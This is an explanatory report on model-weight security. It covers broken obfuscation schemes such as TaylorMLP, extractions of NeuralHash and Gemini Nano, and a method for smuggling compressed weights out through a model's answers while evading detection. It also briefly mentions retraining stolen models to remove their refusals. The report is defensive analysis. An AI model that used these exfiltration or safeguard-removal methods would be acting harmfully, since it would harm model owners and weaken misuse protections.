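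Hanyi Zhou and colleagues also propose two new operations that mix columns and rows together. With these added, Collapse did no better on average than an attacker who sees only the outputs. But ArrowCloak had been about as successful against ArrowMatch, and an attack designed for ArrowCloak broke it a year later. Zhou and colleagues tested their defence only against the existing version of Collapse, and they don't claim that the defence is secure in general.

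All three attacks depend on a public model as a reference, which an attacker wouldn't have if the owner trained the model from scratch and never published a version. Collapse could still remove the masks, since its first two stages don't use the public model, but the attacker would need another way to recover the order and scale of the columns. The results therefore apply more to fine-tuned versions of public models than to a company's own unpublished ones.

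Designers are still looking for a scheme that is both fast and secure. Wang, Guan and colleagues propose one in *SLIM* (2026). They write that existing schemes with security guarantees are slow and the efficient ones are insecure.

Better access to hardware may make the disguise unnecessary. TZ-LLM, which Wang, Shi and colleagues presented in 2026, protects a language model with TrustZone, the trusted environment in many phone processors, and gives that environment direct access to the phone's AI chip. Huang and colleagues report that it adds a delay of 5.2 to 28.3 per cent before the first word and 1.3 to 4.9 per cent afterwards, far below the 112-fold slowdown that Xiong and colleagues reported for their comparison. An attacker would then have to break the hardware protection, which the attacks on disguised weights do not attempt. But the approach requires changes to the phone's system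 software, and Huang and colleagues note that app developers still lack widely adopted tools for it.

### Releasing a language model in disguise

Some owners want to let people download a language model without giving them its weights. *Taylor Unswift* (2024) proposed TaylorMLP, a method that needs no trusted hardware. It replaces some of the weights with numbers that produce nearly the same answers but take longer to use. In tests on Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, the disguised version scored 46.0 per cent on average, compared with 46.1 for the original. Attempts to fine-tune the disguised version reduced its score to 7.8 per cent. The slowdown, typically up to eightfold, was meant to discourage large-scale use without permission.

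The method relies on the Taylor series, which approximates a function near a chosen point by a sum of powers. Part of a language model multiplies a weight *w* by *f*(*z* + *b*), where *f* is a fixed public function, *z* comes from the input and *b* is a secret constant. TaylorMLP chooses a point *z*₀ and publishes, for each weight, the numbers

Θₙ = *w* × *f*⁽ⁿ⁾(*u*) / *n*!

where *u* is *z*₀ + *b*, and *f*⁽ⁿ⁾ is the *n*th derivative of *f*. The user multiplies these numbers by powers of *z* − *z*₀ and adds them up, without ever seeing *w* or *b*.

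But each weight now comes with several published numbers that depend on the same two unknowns, *w* and *u*. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, divided one of these numbers by another, which cancels *w*. Suppose *f*(*u*) is *u*³, with *w* = 2 and *u* = 5. Then Θ₁ is 2 × 3*u*², or 150, and Θ₂ is 2 × 3*u*, or 30. Dividing 150 by 30 gives *u* = 5, and putting that into Θ₂ gives *w* = 30 / (3 × 5) = 2. The functions in real language models are more complicated, but a computer can solve the equation numerically.

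Yang and colleagues tested six models with between 125 million and 13 billion weights. They recovered 99.76 to 100 per cent of the disguised weights with an error below 1 per cent. Recovering the largest model's weights took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, at an estimated cost of $0.22. Rounding errors caused the few failures.

The accuracy figures for TaylorMLP still stand, but the poor results of fine-tuning the disguised model no longer protect it, because an attacker can recover the original weights and fine-tune those. The attacker can also avoid the slowdown by running the recovered model. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that a scheme that fails to hide the weights also fails to slow users down if recovering the weights and running the original takes less computation than running the released version.

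Their attack doesn't rule out other ways of releasing weights. They recommend that future designers define exactly what an attacker must not achieve, prove security from a well-studied assumption, and then invite attacks.

### How long the disguises lasted

Four of these protections have a published date and a later published break.

| Protection | Published | Break published | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
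| ModelObfuscator | July 2023 | October 2024 | 15 months |
| TaylorMLP | October 2024 | June 2025 | 8 months |
| ArrowCloak | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
| LoRO | Late 2025 | September 2026 | Under a year |

The intervals measure how long it took academics to become interested, develop an attack and publish it. They probably overstate the difficulty for a dedicated attacker, who doesn't have to write a paper. Once an attack exists, it can run in minutes. Broken schemes are also overrepresented in the published results, because researchers who try and fail to break a scheme seldom publish.

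In a July 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues see a limit common to all model obfuscation. However an owner hides the structure and weights, the protected parts must still combine to produce the original answers, and this exposes information that an attacker can use. This is a judgement about known designs and has not been proved. It fits both ModelObfuscator, whose true weights appeared at run time, and DynaMO, whose true weights never appear but whose disguised weights work just as well.

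They are similarly cautious about permission checks. MMGuard, for instance, ties a model to one app by deriving a key from the app's signature, and a copied model gives poor answers without that key. But the code that derives the key and unpacks the weights runs on the attacker's device, so a host attacker can study or modify it, as with OML's permission check.

But Huang and colleagues don't consider model theft trivial. Custom encryption and unusual runtimes can make it much harder to find a model and extract it in usable form. Most of the published attacks assume a standard format or a known scheme, so an attacker who meets a new one has to do the first part of the work by hand.

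Many shipped models don't pose even that obstacle. The survey describes THEMIS, an automated research tool that adds a hidden mark to models already inside apps, so that owners can recognise stolen copies. It must rebuild each model in an editable form and then alter some of its weights. It succeeded with 327 of 403 apps from Google Play. The 76 failures resulted mainly from defences against modified apps and from unfamiliar decryption code, so at most 19 per cent of the apps in this sample had protection that stopped the tool. The proportion among all apps may differ, and some of the 327 may have had weaker protection that the tool overcame.

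## Why valuable models attract skilled reverse engineers

Academics carried out most of the published attacks on obfuscated models. To attract them, a scheme only had to be interesting enough for a paper. People who warn about the limits of obfuscation usually assume that a valuable model will also attract skilled people who want the model itself and will work through the obfuscation to get it.

### What a thief gets

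Training a leading model takes chips, data, specialists and many experiments, and the result is a file of numbers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are old now, and each new generation has needed exponentially more computing, according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026).

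Published costs can also leave out much of what a thief avoids paying for. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported $5.6 million for the final training run of its V3 model, but this excludes the earlier research and experiments. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) cites an analysts' estimate of well over $500 million for the company's hardware.

Running a stolen model is cheap by comparison. RAND put the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens for models from GPT-4's time, so $78 million would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens. The thief also needs to know the model's design, but RAND notes that the structure of the weights might reveal it.

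A copy of the weights file works as well as the original, so an attacker who succeeds once has the whole model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen weights work immediately, whereas a stolen training method helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly. RAND cites models from Meta and Mistral as examples.

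The most expensive models usually run on their developers' servers, and the models inside phones and browsers are far smaller. The premise that valuable models attract skilled reverse engineers therefore matters most for proposals like OML, which would let anyone download a protected copy of a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Who the attackers are

RAND sorts attackers into five levels by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Its 2026 report keeps the definitions unchanged.

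| Level | People and time | Budget up to | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some security expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, or an insider | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
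| 5 | 1,000 specialists with methods years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

The attack in the earlier example took 2,000 hours and cost $200,000, which puts it on the third level. Ten people working 40 hours a week could finish it in five weeks if they can divide the work. Obfuscation of that strength would keep out attackers on the first two levels but only briefly delay those on the third.

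RAND designed its attacker levels for break-ins at AI companies, where outsiders start without access. The owner of a phone with an on-device model already has the model file, so even a hobbyist doesn't need to break in. An AI agent that costs a few dollars per attempt also fits easily within the first level's budget.

It is hard to deter states by making attacks more expensive. RAND warns that the full cost of developing an attack overstates the cost to a state of each use, because states reuse their tools. A deobfuscator built for one protected model could also work on the next. But even the most capable states, which can run more than 100 fourth-level operations a year, have to choose their targets, and they are unlikely to choose a phone's speech recogniser.

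The levels describe what attackers can do, but their reasons for attacking also vary. A competitor may want to avoid the cost of training or learn how a rival achieved a result. It would have trouble selling a copied model openly because the owner might recognise it. Criminals have less to lose if the copy is recognised, and may want a model that runs without the owner's restrictions. A state might want a capability that its own companies lack, and can use it in secret.

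Some attackers have goals other than keeping or selling the model. Huang and colleagues describe someone who extracts a traffic-sign recogniser from an app, adds a hidden flaw and puts the altered model back. The app would then misread signs that carry a particular mark. Researchers may want to test the owner's claims, and hobbyists often just want to see whether they can extract the model. These people can justify putting in work worth far more than the model's sale price.

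### NeuralHash

The best-documented extraction of a shipped model is that of Apple's NeuralHash, and money was not the motive. In August 2021 Apple announced that it would check photos being uploaded to iCloud against a database of known child abuse images. The check relied on NeuralHash, a small neural network that turns each photo into a 96-bit code and is meant to give similar photos similar codes.

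According to The Register's *Apple didn't engage with the infosec world on CSAM scanning* (2021), the model had apparently been on iPhones since at least 14 December 2020. It attracted little attention for eight months. About ten days after Apple's announcement, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar created a public project for converting it, according to ecosyste.ms' archived record, *AppleNeuralHash2ONNX*.

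OSnews dates the release of the code to Tuesday 17 August. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) quotes a report that puts the release on the Wednesday and the first collision "hours later". A collision is a pair of different images that produce the same hash. Outsiders therefore had a working copy within two weeks of the announcement, and a way to fool it within about another day.

The NeuralHash model had little protection. Ygvar instructs readers to copy four files from a system folder, most of them with "NeuralHash" in their names, although MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) describes the code as hidden in iOS. The description of the network was compressed in a standard Apple format, and the weights needed no decoding.

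The converted model was as good as the original for any practical purpose. When Ygvar compared the codes that different devices produced for the same image, the converted model's code differed from that of Apple's iOS simulator in one bit out of 96. The codes from an iPad and a Mac, both running Apple's own version, differed in nine bits.

In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues extracted the NeuralHash model from a Mac themselves and showed what an attacker could do with it. NeuralHash converts a photo into 128 numbers, combines these into 96 sums, and sets each bit of a 96-bit hash by the sign of the corresponding sum. Someone with the weights can calculate how each pixel affects each sum and adjust the pixels slightly until all 96 signs match those of a chosen target.

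They tried this on 10,000 photos, using 20,580 dog pictures in place of Apple's secret database. They forced a match for about 91 per cent of the photos, after an average of 1,190 small adjustments. The changes were often hard to see. An attacker could use such images to set off false alarms or make an innocent person look guilty.

Apple responded that the extracted version of NeuralHash was not the one it would use. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* argues that the collision was unsurprising and changed little, but the case still shows how quickly interest can raise a model's break rate. People examined NeuralHash because Apple planned to run it on their photos. Stealing it would have saved little in training costs, since it has only 1.8 million weights.

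### Language models in browsers and phones

Google ships Gemini Nano, a small language model, with its Chrome browser. In 2024, the user wave-on-discord uploaded a 1.78-gigabyte weights file to the *gemini-nano* repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The model card, *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, gives the folder where Chrome keeps the file and explains how to run the model from a web page the reader creates, using Google's MediaPipe software. The instructions include no deobfuscation step.

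The uploader didn't have to understand the model, either. In the notes in *gemini nano extracted from chrome*, the uploader first warned that the model wouldn't be very coherent because it lacked further training. In a later update, the uploader wrote that the model did seem to have had some further training, and that they didn't know what an accompanying adapter was for.

Google has since made the weights even easier to find. By May 2026, Chrome was downloading a multi-gigabyte weights file to desktop computers by default, according to Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026). Google's *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* describes the model's runtime software as open source. Dejan's *What does Gemini think about your brand?* calls the model's definition secret, but approximately reconstructs the instructions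 Chrome gives the model for detecting scams.

Encryption did not protect the safety files for Apple Intelligence, the AI features in Apple's products. BlueFalconHD published the decrypted files and a way to retrieve the key in *Decrypted Generative Model Safety Files for Apple Intelligence*. The release did not include the model's weights.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable extraction of the main weights of Apple's language models or of Phi Silica, the small model that Microsoft ships with Windows. Competent people may have tried and failed, succeeded and kept quiet, or had little reason to try. Apple (2025) gave app developers direct access to its on-device model, so they can build on it without extracting anything.

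These cases support the claim that models attract skilled people, including people who expect no payment. But NeuralHash and Gemini Nano were barely protected, so they are poor evidence of whether such people would persist against strong obfuscation, or of how long a heavily protected model would last.

### Imitation and insiders

A thief can get a model without attacking its obfuscation. RAND lists 38 methods of stealing weights or their equivalent, including distillation, or training a substitute on the original's answers. At RAND's estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, generating a billion tokens costs $5,000. A customer would pay more, but even at ten times that rate, a billion tokens would cost $50,000, a quarter of the price of the 2,000-hour attack.

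Brown and colleagues note that the substitute usually performs significantly worse than the original. It may still be good enough for someone who wants a single skill, but not for someone who needs the model's full ability. The experts RAND interviewed agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was highly uncertain.

A competitor that mainly wants to know how a model works can talk to the people who built it. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated bribery, casual conversations with employees, and similar threats highly feasible for all five levels of attacker. An employee may be able to explain in an hour what would take months to reconstruct from an obfuscated graph.

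### Stealing weights from a server

Weights on a server are harder to reach but normally carry no obfuscation. Brown and colleagues studied an intruder who has already broken into a server and found unencrypted weights, but must get them out without being noticed. The intruder opens fake customer accounts and hides pieces of the file in the model's ordinary answers. The number of days this takes is

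*T* = *M* × *c* / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

where *M* is the size of the model in bits, *c* the fraction that remains after compression, *E* the number of bits each account receives per day, *N* the number of accounts, and *s* the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. If the owner has a probability *p* of noticing the theft on any given day, the intruder succeeds with a probability of (1 − *p*)ᵀ.

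Suppose that stealing the uncompressed file would take 160 days and that the owner has a 2 per cent chance of noticing each day. The theft would then have a 4 per cent chance of success. Compressing the file to a sixteenth of its size would cut the time to ten days and raise the chance of success to 82 per cent.

Companies already compress models, but they need the result to run fast, whereas a thief can accept a slow and expensive repair after the theft. Brown and colleagues divide the weights into small groups and replace each group with the closest entry in a shared list, so the file mostly stores entry numbers. They compress the differences between the original weights and their replacements in the same way. The thief later restores the approximate weights and trains the model a little more to correct the damage.

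On a language model with 1.5 billion weights, this reduced storage from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, while accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell by 1.6 per cent. The repair used a billion tokens, compared with 7 trillion for the original training. Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may shrink by a factor of 100 or more. For a model with 70 billion weights, however, they infer this from the size of the errors in the weights, not from tests of a repaired copy.

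Their calculation leaves out the initial break-in, which may be the hardest part, and assumes that no special hardware protects the weights. They also tested defences and preferred watermarks, hidden marks in the weights that let an owner identify a stolen copy. A watermark could deter a company that wants to sell the model, but not a state that uses it in secret.

When attackers have easier ways to steal a model, they break its obfuscation less often, but the model isn't necessarily safer. If thieves take the weights from the training server, the obfuscation on the shipped copy remains unbroken but has still failed to protect the owner's investment. If the owner's servers are well defended, the copy in customers' hands may be the easiest one to attack.

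### When a free model is good enough

People have less reason to steal a model if they can download a similar one for free. In the reverse-engineering tests described earlier, the freely downloadable Kimi K3 did about as well as two leading paid models. Those tests were narrow, but someone who wanted a model only for such work would gain little by stealing either paid model.

Muffett takes this argument much further in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, a response to RAND. Muffett argues that protecting weights will matter less as models improve, and compares the effort to failed attempts to control cryptography, music copying and the source code of Unix, AT&T's operating system. Universities received that code under strict legal conditions, which people largely ignored. Around 1995 the free system Linux became a credible replacement, and Unix became a commodity.

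Muffett thinks AI is repeating this history much faster. Less than two years after the first leak of a major company's model, people were running models with 671 billion weights on $1,500 computers. Muffett therefore thinks developers should publish as much as possible and compete by staying ahead.

The Unix story supports only part of this. By Muffett's dates, the restrictions lasted about 20 years, although people copied the code throughout. They became pointless when a free substitute arrived. Volunteers could write much of Linux in their spare time, but training a leading model takes a lot of hardware. Free models may therefore depend on companies that choose to release them. If those companies stopped, the best protected models could keep their lead for longer.

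Muffett's advice is also about how to compete. It may well be right for a company whose only worry is losing customers to a free rival, but it doesn't deal with models that would be dangerous to publish.

### How fast the value fades

Even without a free substitute, a model loses value as training an equal one gets cheaper. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who could train a model has no reason to spend more on stealing one than on training an equivalent.

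If that rate continues and computing accounts for the whole cost, a model equivalent to one that cost $100 million would cost $50 million after eight months and about $27 million after fifteen. Published breaks of the four model protections compared earlier appeared between eight and fifteen months after the protections were published. A protection that lasts that long can therefore hold until the cost of replacing the model has fallen by at least half.

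The model's remaining value could still be many times the cost of an attack. The 2,000-hour attack has an even chance of success, so it is worthwhile as long as the prize exceeds $400,000. The replacement cost of the $100 million model stays above that threshold for more than five years, while that of a $2 million model falls below it after about 19 months. In either case, the release of a free model of equal quality would immediately remove most of the incentive.

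A model's replacement cost is a poor measure of its value to someone who couldn't train one at any price, such as a criminal group without the necessary chips or staff. Owners can shorten the useful life of a stolen copy by updating the model. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* describes regular updates to Gemini Nano, so an extracted copy soon falls behind the current version, though it still runs and is good enough for some uses.

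### Harm that may not fade

A model loses commercial value as rivals surpass it, but it keeps the abilities that can be used to do harm. A thief who has the weights can use the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring, and can train it further to remove its refusals.

Some of these dangers may shrink with time. A model that can find flaws in today's software becomes less useful to an attacker as companies fix those flaws. But a model that could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon might stay dangerous for decades. Its theft would matter less only if people could get equivalent help elsewhere.

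This changes how long protection has to last. In the earlier example, a break rate of 5 per cent a year hardly mattered to an owner who needed only two years of protection. Over 20 years, it adds up to a 64 per cent chance of a break. One break is enough, and the owner can't recall the copies.

The relevant attackers may also be different. A model with military uses could justify an operation on RAND's fourth or fifth level, even if a competitor would no longer pay for it. RAND advises developers to consider whether a model's risks justify controlling access before they publish its weights. Developers face the same question before shipping a dangerous model in obfuscated form, because a buyer who defeats the obfuscation effectively has the published weights.
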